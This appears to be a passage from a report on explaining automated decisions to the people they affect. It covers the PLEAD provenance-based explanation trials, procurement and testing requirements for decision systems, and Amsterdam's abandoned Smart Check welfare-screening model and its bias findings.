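A true explanation can still fail if people misread it or trust it too much. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) cite evidence that explanations can improve people's understanding of certain automated decisions, as well as research suggesting that no single approach suits every case. Other experiments, which Afroogh and colleagues collect to support their argument against the field, are less encouraging:

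- In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased AI system lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even though it explained its predictions. The explanations did not help them notice the bias.
- Explanations from large language models made people rely more on the models' answers, whether the answers were right or wrong.
- People trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

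Most of these people were using a system's advice, whereas a refused applicant wants to find a mistake and may read more critically. The placebo result is still worrying for applicants, because it suggests people can find an explanation convincing without learning anything from it. Afroogh and colleagues also describe a review of 34 explanation systems in which Hoffman found that interactive systems did most to help people make sense of the AI, though few systems were interactive. This gives some support to what-if access.

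Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin studied people on the losing side. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked in general, and another learned how it had reached its recommendation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal changed as follows:

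| Explanation | Intention to appeal (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

The general description lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the individual explanation, which lowered it by 0.93, although a description that is the same for everyone gives a litigant nothing specific to dispute. In the study, explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. That is a benefit, especially for someone who has rightly lost.

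But the study can't show whether fewer appeals would be good. The rulings were imaginary, so none was right or wrong, and people who face a real loss may behave differently. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two values in contesting a decision: correcting errors and respecting the litigant's dignity. An explanation that makes people feel respected but discourages justified appeals would serve dignity while leaving errors uncorrected.

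A deployer can test for this before it sends any explanations to the public. It could show volunteers a mixture of correct decisions and decisions with a planted error, such as another person's debt, and calculate

share of wrong decisions appealed − share of correct decisions appealed

Suppose volunteers appeal 60% of both wrong and correct decisions without an explanation, and 45% of both with one. The difference between the two rates is zero in both cases, so the explanation has only discouraged appeals. If volunteers with an explanation instead appeal 80% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the correct ones, the difference is 60 percentage points, and the explanation is helping them find mistakes.

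## The PLEAD project: specifying explanations before a system is built

A deployer can rerun a model on corrected details only if it has kept the original details and the model. In 2019 computer scientists at King's College London and legal researchers at the University of Southampton began working out how to plan such records in advance, starting from the sentences an affected person should be able to read. They spent three months on a trial loan system with the ICO, which hosted two workshops. They continued with PLEAD (Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions), a longer project whose partners included the credit agency Experian and the school admissions team of Southampton City Council.

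In PLEAD's method, called explainability by design, an organisation decides before it builds a system which explanations it will owe people. The researchers also look beyond the model, which Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) describe in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* as only one step in a longer process. For example, a lender may refuse someone because a credit report was out of date. LIME or SHAP would show that the report counted against the applicant but not how old it was.

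### From questions to records

The trial system imitates an online lender. A model estimates the chance that a loan will end in a charge-off, meaning the lender stops expecting repayment. The system automatically rejects an application if the chance is above 50% and approves it if the chance is 20% or less. A loan officer decides the cases in between, although in the trial a program played the officer.

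In the workshops, the team collected questions people might ask about a loan decision, using the GDPR and British equality law as a guide. They grouped the questions, noted who would ask them and which legal duty an answer would meet, and wrote sample answers. Then they marked every item in the sample answers that the system would have to record to produce them. For example, if an answer names the officer who reviewed a case, the system has to store who reviewed what.

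This produced 13 kinds of explanation. Most are for the applicant and cover matters such as whether a person took part, where the data came from and whether the data were up to date. Others, such as who selected the training data, are for the lender. The trial system could provide eight of the 13. The team left out three about fairness and discrimination because experts disagree on the definitions. It left out two more, about how the lender sets its rules and keeps checking the system, because staff would have to document those facts outside the software.

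None of the 13 covers how much weight each fact had in the model's output, which is a large part of what refused applicants usually want to know when they ask why.

### One loan, from the record to the sentence

The trial system stores its provenance record in PROV, a standard format for describing where information came from. A PROV record contains entities, such as an application form or a score, activities, such as running the model, and agents, the people, organisations or programs responsible. Labelled links connect them, so a program can trace a decision back to everything that contributed to it. These are the main contents of the record for an invented application, number 48:

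| Item | What the record contains | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Application | $35,000 over 60 months to combine existing debts; income of $90,000; more than ten years in the job | Applicant 48 |
| Credit history | First credit in 2006, nine open accounts, no bankruptcies | Credit agency |
| Credit score | 700 to 704 | FICO |
| Automated assessment | 35.4% chance of charge-off; approval recommended | A computer acting for the lender |
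| Review | Loan refused | Credit officer 112 |

The 35.4% chance fell between the two thresholds, so the case went to the officer, who refused the loan although the software had recommended approval.

Suppose the applicant asks whether the decision was fully automated. A program starts at the decision and follows the links backwards until it finds an activity that the designers labelled as led by a human. From that activity it collects the officer's number and the items the officer used. A second program puts these into a prepared sentence and takes care of the grammar. Huynh and colleagues print the finished sentence for application 34, which the same officer reviewed. With the details of application 48, and slightly reworded, it would be:

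> No. Credit officer 112 reviewed the automated recommendation and made the decision using that recommendation, your application, a credit reference and a FICO score.

The sentence is accurate, and an auditor could check it against the record. But it omits what would probably interest this applicant most, that the officer overruled a recommendation to approve the loan. A better template could include that fact, because it is in the record. No template could supply the officer's reason, because the published record doesn't contain one. A lender that wants officers to give reasons has to decide this before anyone designs the screen they work on.

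The record also includes times. The whole assessment took less than half a second because a program played the officer. At a real lender, the times would help show whether a review was more than symbolic, which was the issue that decided most of the Uber drivers' cases. They would not be enough to settle it, and Huynh and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could determine from the record whether a person's involvement was meaningful.

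### Turning requirements into software

PLEAD turned the loan trial into a general procedure, which Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, tried out on credit cards and school places. It begins with someone who knows the law and the business. This person lists the explanations that the organisation must give, with the minimum content and a sample text for each. A data engineer then carries out four tasks:

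1. Design the provenance record so that it will contain everything the sample texts mention.
2. Write a query for each explanation that finds the relevant items in the record.
3. Turn each sample sentence into a template with gaps. A small dictionary switches between "your credit score" for the applicant and "the borrower's credit score" for bank staff.
4. Set up the Explanation Assistant, a separate program that receives data from the decision system and returns finished text, and try it on sample decisions.

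Afterwards, the people who commissioned the system judge whether the explanations suit their readers.

The team chose templates over a language model because explanations required by law must be precise, and language models can invent facts. Templates also have limits. The Southampton lawyer Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, quoted by King's College London, said the explanations should "support rather than substitute human intervention".

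Because the Explanation Assistant is separate, a lender can rewrite its explanations when the law changes without touching the system that makes the decisions. This works only if the log already contains the necessary data. During the two trials, the engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times. Sometimes the query did not return a fact required for a sentence, and sometimes the record had never included it. Engineers can add the missing item and rerun the case in a trial, but in a live system they can add it only for future decisions, so people already refused may never get that part of the explanation.

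### What the borrower reads and what the bank's staff read

*A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2022) includes sample texts for another invented loan, number 437, which show how one record can produce very different explanations. In one sample, the borrower learns that the bank declined the application because of negative credit history. The text lists three late payments with their record numbers and explains how to request a review. A borrower who paid one of those bills on time can find that entry and dispute it. In a later sample, the bank reconsiders after new evidence about two of the payments and offers a loan.

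The text for the bank's staff adds that the borrower scored 715 and needed 750, and that 715 could have justified a loan of up to £10,000. The bank ruled that amount out because it differed by more than the permitted 20%, presumably from the sum requested. The borrower's text leaves out both scores and the £10,000 figure, though the borrower might have been happy with that amount. Tsakalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the staff texts are more detailed and that borrowers would probably need more than the samples give them. The industry partners had approved the samples.

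The staff text also shows that the credit report dated from 3 October 2020 and that an officer reviewed the decision four and a half months later, on 18 February 2021. The borrower's text gives neither date. One of the three records is a "late payment" in the borrower's text but a "missed payment" in the staff text, a difference that could matter in a dispute.

The school example is more complete because the rules for allocating places are readable. An invented child, Chris, doesn't get into his parents' first choice, Bassett Green Primary. The letter lists the school's five criteria in order of priority, from children in public care to children who live nearest. Chris qualified only on distance and ranked 33rd, but the places ran out at rank 18. A parent who knows that the council measured the distance wrongly, or overlooked a sibling at the school, can see whether correcting the mistake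 would have changed the decision.

The sample letter gives the school 175 places, but the numbers admitted under the five criteria add up to 185. If the other figures are right, only eight places were left for children who lived nearby, not 18. Chris misses out either way, but his parents could reasonably ask an appeal panel about the extra ten children. The sample letters are illustrations, not letters to real families, but they still show that text generated from a record needs checking, because fluent sentences and a precise table can make an error harder to notice.

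### How the team evaluated it, and what it cost

Eight people from the credit agency and four from the school admissions team discussed the texts in focus groups and interviews. Huynh and colleagues describe the feedback as overwhelmingly positive, and Tsakalakis and colleagues report that everyone in the focus groups thought the explanations went further than their organisation's current practice. No refused borrower or disappointed parent took part, so the trials don't show whether the people who would receive the texts could understand them or use them to find a mistake.

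Neither system made real decisions. The partners could not share personal data, so the team simulated both processes with invented applicants, guided by anonymised data and technical advice from the partners. Anyone can still take the role of an applicant on the project's website, *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions*.

The engineering took surprisingly little time:

| | Credit cards | School places |
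|---|---|---|
| Explanations required | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Developer time | 29.6 days | 3.2 days |
| Developer time per sentence | 6.5 hours | 2 hours |

The credit-card figure includes some work on the Explanation Assistant, which was unfinished when that trial began. The team considers the school figure more typical. At two hours a sentence, the 34 credit-card sentences would take one developer about nine working days.

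These figures exclude several costs that a real organisation would have to pay: the legal work of deciding which explanations to give, most of the work of building the Explanation Assistant, and all the work of connecting it to a live decision system. The last could be the largest, particularly for an old system that doesn't record the necessary data. The developers were researchers on the project who knew the method well, and they estimated their time afterwards from the dates of their edits. The trials are good evidence that writing the explanations need not be expensive once the right records exist, but they don't show what it costs to obtain those records.

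### Records for more than one reader

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose wider record-keeping, from the commissioning of a system to the effects of its decisions, so that a court, regulator or auditor can check the whole process as well as a single result. They call this aim reviewability and take the idea from English administrative law, under which judges examine how a public body reached its decision. Cobbe and colleagues think it would also help with private companies, though they don't want to hold companies to public-sector standards.

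They doubt that explaining models to the public achieves much by itself, because it leaves the people affected to find the faults, which may lie in the system's purpose or in an assumption its designers made. They also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when staff don't record something because it never occurs to them that anyone will need it. Officials in Idaho had this problem when they could not reconstruct how their department had built its budget formula.

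Reviewability doesn't replace individual explanations, because a borrower whose file wrongly lists someone else's debt can't wait for an audit. But both depend on records that someone has to specify in advance, which is easiest when an organisation commissions the system.

### Who needs which explanation

A buyer should start by identifying the people who will ask questions. For a lender, they include the refused applicant, the employee who answers the phone, the officer who reviews complaints and the auditor. The buyer can write each one a sample explanation of an invented case, as the PLEAD team did, and attach these to the invitation to tender so that vendors know what their systems have to produce. Tsakalakis and colleagues recommend giving this work to a "legal engineer", someone with legal training and a solid understanding of technology who works with both the lawyers and the developers.

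Canada's federal government has a useful checklist. The April 2023 version of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. For decisions with little impact, a department can publish a general explanation of common results. Where the impact is greater, anyone who is denied a benefit or service must receive an explanation in plain language of:

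- the role of the system in the decision
- the data about them and the training data, with their sources
- the criteria the system applied to their data
- the output, and how to interpret it
- the main factors behind the decision, with a justification of it

The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025 to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

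British buyers have less settled guidance. On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with four new articles. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these turned a general ban on significant automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, into a more permissive system with safeguards. The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), applies to systems from outside vendors as well as those built in-house. It has chapters on what to tell people about a decision and how to let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The ICO plans to build on the guidance in a statutory code of practice.

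A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Its guidance on AI and automated decisions was still "forthcoming" on 13 November, when it published *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The draft guidance covers only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it would exclude application 48 if a real officer had reviewed it properly. A buyer that wants explanations for such cases should therefore require them in its contract, whatever the final guidance contains.

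### Features and models that staff can explain

The buyer should next ask for a list of every feature, with a plain name, its source and a way to correct it. If the vendor can't give a feature a name that an applicant would understand, or the buyer is unwilling to print that name in a letter, the buyer has good reason to ask why the model needs the feature. Scores from other companies, such as the FICO score in application 48, may need their own explanations.

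The specification should then require a readable model, or the vendor's written results from comparing one with its black box.

### What to log, and for how long

The log has to let someone reconstruct a decision without relying on anyone's memory. For a scoring system it should contain at least these entries:

| Log entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its source and date | The applicant can find a wrong or outdated record |
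| The model version, and the version of the code that prepared the inputs | Staff can run the same calculation again |
| The score, the threshold and any other rule in force that day | The applicant can learn how close they came |
| What each employee saw and did, when, and why | A reviewer can judge whether a person really decided |

A record of the model version is only useful if someone keeps the model. The buyer also needs the code that prepares the inputs. For application 48, the trial system converted a range of 700 to 704 into 702. If a later version of the code used 700 instead, the same model could produce a different score.

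The buyer should keep these records for at least as long as people can challenge the decision. CK's dispute over her phone contract lasted more than five years, so a log that the vendor deletes after twelve months would not have helped her. Data-protection law limits how long organisations can keep personal data, so the buyer has to choose a period and justify it. The buyer also has to protect the log from changes. Tsakalakis and colleagues call it a significant challenge to show that nobody has tampered with an explanation.

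### Rights to put in the contract

A log on the vendor's computers is of little use if the contract doesn't let the buyer read it. In *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021), the American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Erik Lampmann argue that public agencies can deal with this during procurement, without waiting for new legislation. Before signing, an agency can negotiate which information the vendor may protect as a trade secret and which the agency may disclose. Afterwards, it has much less leverage, as Idaho found with its assessment manual.

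The Canadian directive makes some of these rights compulsory. A department that uses proprietary software must obtain and safeguard every released version. The government must keep the right to access and test the system for an audit, investigation or court case, and to authorise outsiders to examine it. If Houston's school district had held such rights, it could have let outsiders check its teachers' scores without publishing the vendor's code.

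These clauses protect the government's access to the material but do not by themselves let it show the material to the person affected. A buyer should add a right to disclose that person's inputs, score and main reasons, and the threshold unless there is a specific reason to withhold it. The buyer should also require the vendor to help with appeals at an agreed price. Otherwise a vendor could comply with the contract but charge so much for each explanation that the buyer stops asking for them.

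### Testing the explanations before paying

Buyers normally test whether a system works before they accept it, and they can test its explanations at the same time. The most basic test is to pick decisions at random, recalculate them from the log and compare the results. If a proportion p of all decisions can't be reproduced, the chance that a sample of n decisions reveals no problem is

(1 − p)ⁿ

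With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. So if all 300 recalculated decisions match, the buyer can be fairly confident that the log is sufficient for at least 99% of cases. The buyer's own staff or an independent tester should recalculate the decisions, since a vendor might fill gaps in the log from its own files without mentioning it.

Next, someone should compare the generated letters with the log. This would catch a payment described as late in one text and missed in another, or a school reported as admitting 185 children to 175 places. It should also catch omissions, such as a letter that doesn't mention that an officer overruled the software.

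The buyer then needs to test the letters on people like those who will receive them, the step PLEAD left out. Some of the letters should contain planted errors. Each volunteer could read a refusal and answer two questions: which facts counted against you, and what would you send us if one of them were wrong? If most people can't answer, the letter needs rewriting, however accurately it reflects the log.

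All these tests must be repeated whenever the vendor retrains the model or changes its inputs. A new feature may not have a plain name yet. In the PLEAD system, the query would miss any item without the right label in the record, so the letter could omit it without warning. Under a similar rule in Canada, federal departments that significantly modify a system must verify again that it complies and update their published impact assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

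### What records cannot supply

Tsakalakis and colleagues conclude that the complexity of data processing doesn't justify a refusal to explain it. Their trials support this for the steps around the model, such as where the data came from, which rule applied and who reviewed the result, but not for the model itself. The record for application 48 contains the inputs and the 35.4% estimate, but nothing about how the inputs led to the estimate. Tsakalakis and colleagues say their records could not capture the weights of the factors, although applicants would probably need them.

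The trial's explanations of which data the system ignored have the same weakness. The record can show that the model never received an applicant's postcode, but if the model did receive it, the record can't show whether it affected the decision. Huynh and colleagues suggest adding results from LIME or SHAP to the record, which would bring in the problems of those methods. They also suggest running hypothetical cases through the system, which would give the lender confirmed counterfactuals but wouldn't show why the model responds as it does.

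Buyers may also lack the skill to set these requirements or the power to insist on them. The Canadian directive addresses the first problem by requiring training for staff and, for all but the lowest-impact systems, a review by outside experts. A national government can refuse to buy from a vendor that rejects its terms. A small council that wants a standard product may have only two or three possible suppliers, none of which will change its software for one customer. It could join other councils to negotiate shared terms, or to pay an independent expert to run the acceptance tests for all of them.

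Even a council with little influence can ask each supplier for a demonstration before signing a contract. It could provide 20 invented cases, some with errors in the data, and ask for the letters the system would send and the log entries behind them. If a supplier can't produce these while competing for the contract, the council has no reason to expect them when a real applicant appeals.

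## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a readable welfare model that was abandoned

A supplier may pass all these tests and still offer a system that the council shouldn't use. Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed a readable model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Staff could trace its results to the data behind them, and the city let outsiders inspect the model. The city then abandoned the project because it could not show that the model treated applicants fairly.

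MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined Smart Check together and published their findings in June 2025. Their account of the live trial is less favourable than the city's own.

### What the city asked for

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. An investigation may delay money the applicant urgently needs. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. But missing a mistake can also do harm, because people who receive too much have to pay it back, and some fall into debt.

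The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city aimed to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform caseworkers. According to a projection in one internal document, the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the purpose was to protect people from debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

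Officials knew how badly such a project could go. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child-care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the resulting scandal brought the government down in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

### The model and its fifteen features

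The city chose an explainable boosting machine (EBM), the additive model that gives each feature its own readable curve. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) favours understandable models in general because staff can see how they reached a result and judge whether the grounds were reasonable. The handbook warns of "procedural harm", which occurs when a model uses a characteristic that should not matter, even if it predicts well. One example is a hiring model that penalises applicants for having more experience than the job needs.

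Smart Check used 15 features, including whether the applicant had previously applied for or received benefits, their total assets, and how many addresses the city had on file for them. The city excluded gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcode that might stand in for ethnicity. The city's handbook explains why this may not be enough. In its example of an imaginary school admissions system, the administrator removes nationality but keeps the postcode, and the school still admits hardly any foreign pupils.

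The model gave each application a risk score, and the city sent anyone above 0.56 for further checks. An EBM adds up contributions on the log-odds scale, where a score of 0.56 corresponds to about 0.24. Suppose one applicant's contributions add up to 0.5, including 0.4 for having four addresses on file. This gives a score of 0.62. Without the contribution from the addresses, the score would be 0.52, and the city would not have flagged the application. A caseworker who knows this can check whether the four addresses are correct. But the calculation can't show whether frequent moves, which may result from leaving a violent partner or losing a tenancy, are a good reason to investigate someone.

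*Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, states that Smart Check made clear which data had led to each flag. One employee then checked whether the flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city gave staff training and written instructions to keep them from trusting the model too much. The entry does not describe the screen staff saw or promise applicants the same information.

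The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), a press release about a survey, reports that flagged applicants often got no clear reason and no effective way to contest the suspicion. This is weak evidence, because the press release gives no source for the claim and misdates the end of the project. Still, everything the city published about the model's explanations concerns city staff.

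### What the model learned from

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, in which its employees had judged whether a case was "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted this label was open to interpretation. The model's curves therefore describe what earlier staff considered worth investigating, which may differ from what applicants had done wrong. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that past bias would carry over. If caseworkers had been wrong more often about one ethnic group, the model could predict more fraud in that group. Someone reading the curves could not tell that caseworkers' mistakes had shaped them.

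The past cases also differed from ordinary applications. More than 50% of them carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. This changes what a score means. If the two populations are otherwise alike, the correction is

real odds = odds from the model × (odds among real applicants / odds in the training data)

A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. With shares of 50% and 7%, the corrected odds are about 0.096 to 1, so an applicant at the threshold would have roughly a 9% chance of deserving investigation, not 56%. This estimate is rough because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the share who had made mistakes. Still, the example shows that someone can follow every step of a calculation and badly misread the answer.

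### Testing the first model

In May 2022 the city's analysts tried the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city compared groups by the share of their members the model wrongly flagged, reasoning that needless investigations are a burden that all groups should bear equally.

Lighthouse Reports shows how much depends on that choice, using the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

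| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

On the city's measure, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. But when it flagged a Dutch applicant, the flag was more likely to be a mistake. The first three measures are connected:

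share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that were wrong

If the city makes the left-hand side equal for two groups while a larger share of its flags are wrong in one of them, it has to flag the two groups at different rates. So it can't remove every kind of inequality by adjusting the model. Somebody has to decide which kind matters most, and reading the model's curves doesn't help them decide.

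The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team then ran the same test on its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting the past

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it could not correct the bias. It kept the same past cases but changed how much each one counted in training. Suppose staff had labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. The team could count each labelled Western case as 1.25 cases and each unlabelled one as 0.83, so that both kinds added up to 50. It would do the reverse for the non-Western cases. Nationality would then no longer predict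 the label, and features linked to nationality would lose some of their influence. (The counts are invented, but the city moved the weights in these directions.)

On the city's measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. But it still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the share of its flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap widened.

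A caseworker could give a completely faithful account of one applicant's score without mentioning the reweighting. The city had used nationality to decide how much each past case counted, and those weights shaped the curves. But nationality was not one of the 15 features, so it would never appear among the reasons for a flag.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the correction would not guarantee fairness for people who belonged to several groups. The model might treat migrants fairly on average but discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain districts. The city would find such bias harder to detect in smaller groups because there would be fewer people to compare.

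### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in a pilot between the spring and late summer of 2023. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The journalists found that the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. According to the Pulitzer Center article, it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not tested for.

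The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account on its research website. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the bias test was inconclusive. The journalists' performance figures deserve more weight because they published their code and data, though the city ran the tests for them. The journalists disagree about how the model was compared with caseworkers. The magazine says a person reviewed the same applications at the same time, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening. If so, the city could compare the model only with earlier results from other applicants.

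Both accounts of the model's bias may be right. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 72 of the men and 88 of the women, or 22% more women than men. If the model treated men and women identically, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. A gap in the pilot's results therefore doesn't prove that the model has a lasting fault, but it doesn't justify telling women that the model is fair either.

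Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, as one would expect when over half the cases in the training data carried the label. The city could have raised the threshold to flag fewer people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not identify a cause, even though it had the model, the code and the results by group.

### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. De Zwart had recommended this earlier that month, arguing that the city had not shown the algorithm to be useful or necessary enough to justify the risk. The city council agreed to the decision the following April. The city puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

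Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. This was reasonable, because a year at the same pace would have brought in several times as many applications, probably enough to tell whether a 22% gap was real. But during that year the city would have been investigating people based on a model it already had reason to distrust.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that stopping was not neutral, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own test had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Berkers and Chen are right that the old process needed the same scrutiny, but that doesn't mean Smart Check would have been an improvement, since in the pilot it was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers.

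### The people who had said no

Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, had asked the city to stop in March 2022, two months before the analysts tried the first model on the previous year's applications. City staff had presented the model to the council in autumn 2021, including the data it used, an early analysis of bias and how it would change the handling of applications. The council was still opposed after two more meetings.

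Some of the council's objections concerned the design. An early version used year of birth, and the council argued that treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory. The city removed age and cut the number of features. Other objections would have applied to any model, even a perfectly readable and accurate one. The council thought it disproportionate to process so many people's personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it complained that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control.

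The 3% figure supports the council's point. If a city screens 1,600 applications and 48 are fraudulent, a model that flags 160 people and catches every fraudster still flags 112 people who have committed no fraud. The point needs qualifying because Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud and can leave people in debt. Recipients might welcome help with such mistakes, but the city proposed to find them by sending people to its enforcement department.

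De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, says the council distrusted Smart Check from the start and wanted to know whether it would work to their advantage or disadvantage. She agrees that the caseworkers' decisions were discriminatory too, and says the council had always said so. Fear of a scandal was reasonable, since Groot Wassink later gave the risk of discrimination as his reason for stopping the project.

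The city consulted the council early enough for its advice to change the features, but did not let it reject the project. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* acknowledges that helping to design a system can be very different from helping to decide whether to use it, and that the city may decide against citizens' advice. Elected councillors had even less influence, because they learned of the project only in the month the city planned to start the pilot.

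The survey behind the Max Planck Society's press release suggests why a city should ask recipients directly. Researchers asked more than 3,200 people in the US and UK to choose between waiting for a human decision on benefits and getting a faster one from AI with a higher risk of wrongful refusal. Recipients were more sceptical of AI than non-recipients, who overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when paid for accurate guesses. Offering an appeal to a human increased trust only slightly. The choices were hypothetical and concerned decisions on benefits, not selection for investigation. Still, officials who have never claimed welfare could easily make the same misjudgement.

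An organisation planning such a system can therefore ask the people it will affect whether they want it before asking which features it should use. The organisation doesn't have to give them a veto, but it should tell them at the start which decisions are still open, and answer their objections in writing if it goes ahead.

### Explained but not justified

Smart Check could produce a faithful explanation of why it had flagged someone, but the city needed more than that to justify the flag. It had little evidence that the label was sound, lost confidence that the model spread its mistakes fairly, and never persuaded the recipients' council that searching for errors in this way was worth the intrusion.

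Most of the damaging evidence did not depend on the model being readable:

| What people found out | What they needed | Would it work on a black box? |
|---|---|---|
| An early version used year of birth | A list of the features | Yes |
| How much each fact added to one applicant's score | The model's own calculation | No, except through a post-hoc estimate |
| The first model wrongly flagged non-Western applicants more often | Results for each group | Yes |
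| Reweighting narrowed one gap and widened others | Results for each group, before and after | Yes |
| The pilot led to more investigations, with little improvement in accuracy | Results compared with caseworkers' | Yes |

Readability did make the project easier to argue about. Staff could see why the model had flagged an applicant, and the journalists could study how it assessed an imaginary one. People could then object to a particular fact instead of to "the algorithm" in general. A list of features allows some of this too, but it doesn't show how strongly each feature counts or in which direction.

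The city's openness mattered at least as much. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, its reporters had spent months or years obtaining similar material from other agencies, but Amsterdam handed over its code and documents at once. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. An organisation with a black-box model could do the same. Even Amsterdam's records had gaps. When officials repeated parts of their analysis for the journalists, they could not recreate the original split between training and test cases, and some results differed.

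The city was able to stop the project because it had set conditions for success in advance, measured the results, and had an alderman willing to act on them. If it had relied only on the clarity of the explanations, it might have kept a model that staff found easy to follow but that wrongly sent investigators to some groups more often than others.

### Amsterdam since the pilot

Caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a mid-2024 letter to councillors, Groot Wassink wrote that the city can't fully prevent bias because everyone has biases. A second employee checks each decision on benefits, and the city planned a pilot that would add random checks to those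 based on suspicion.

Random checks could help with the problem in Smart Check's training data, because a city that investigates only the people it suspects never learns how often everyone else makes mistakes. If random checks found errors in 5% of men's and 5% of women's applications, but staff flagged women more often, the city would have good evidence of bias. However, most of the people checked at random would have done nothing wrong. The city does not appear to have published any results from such checks.

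The City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check. A new advisory council has up to twelve seats, and the City of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six for welfare clients or representatives of their organisations.

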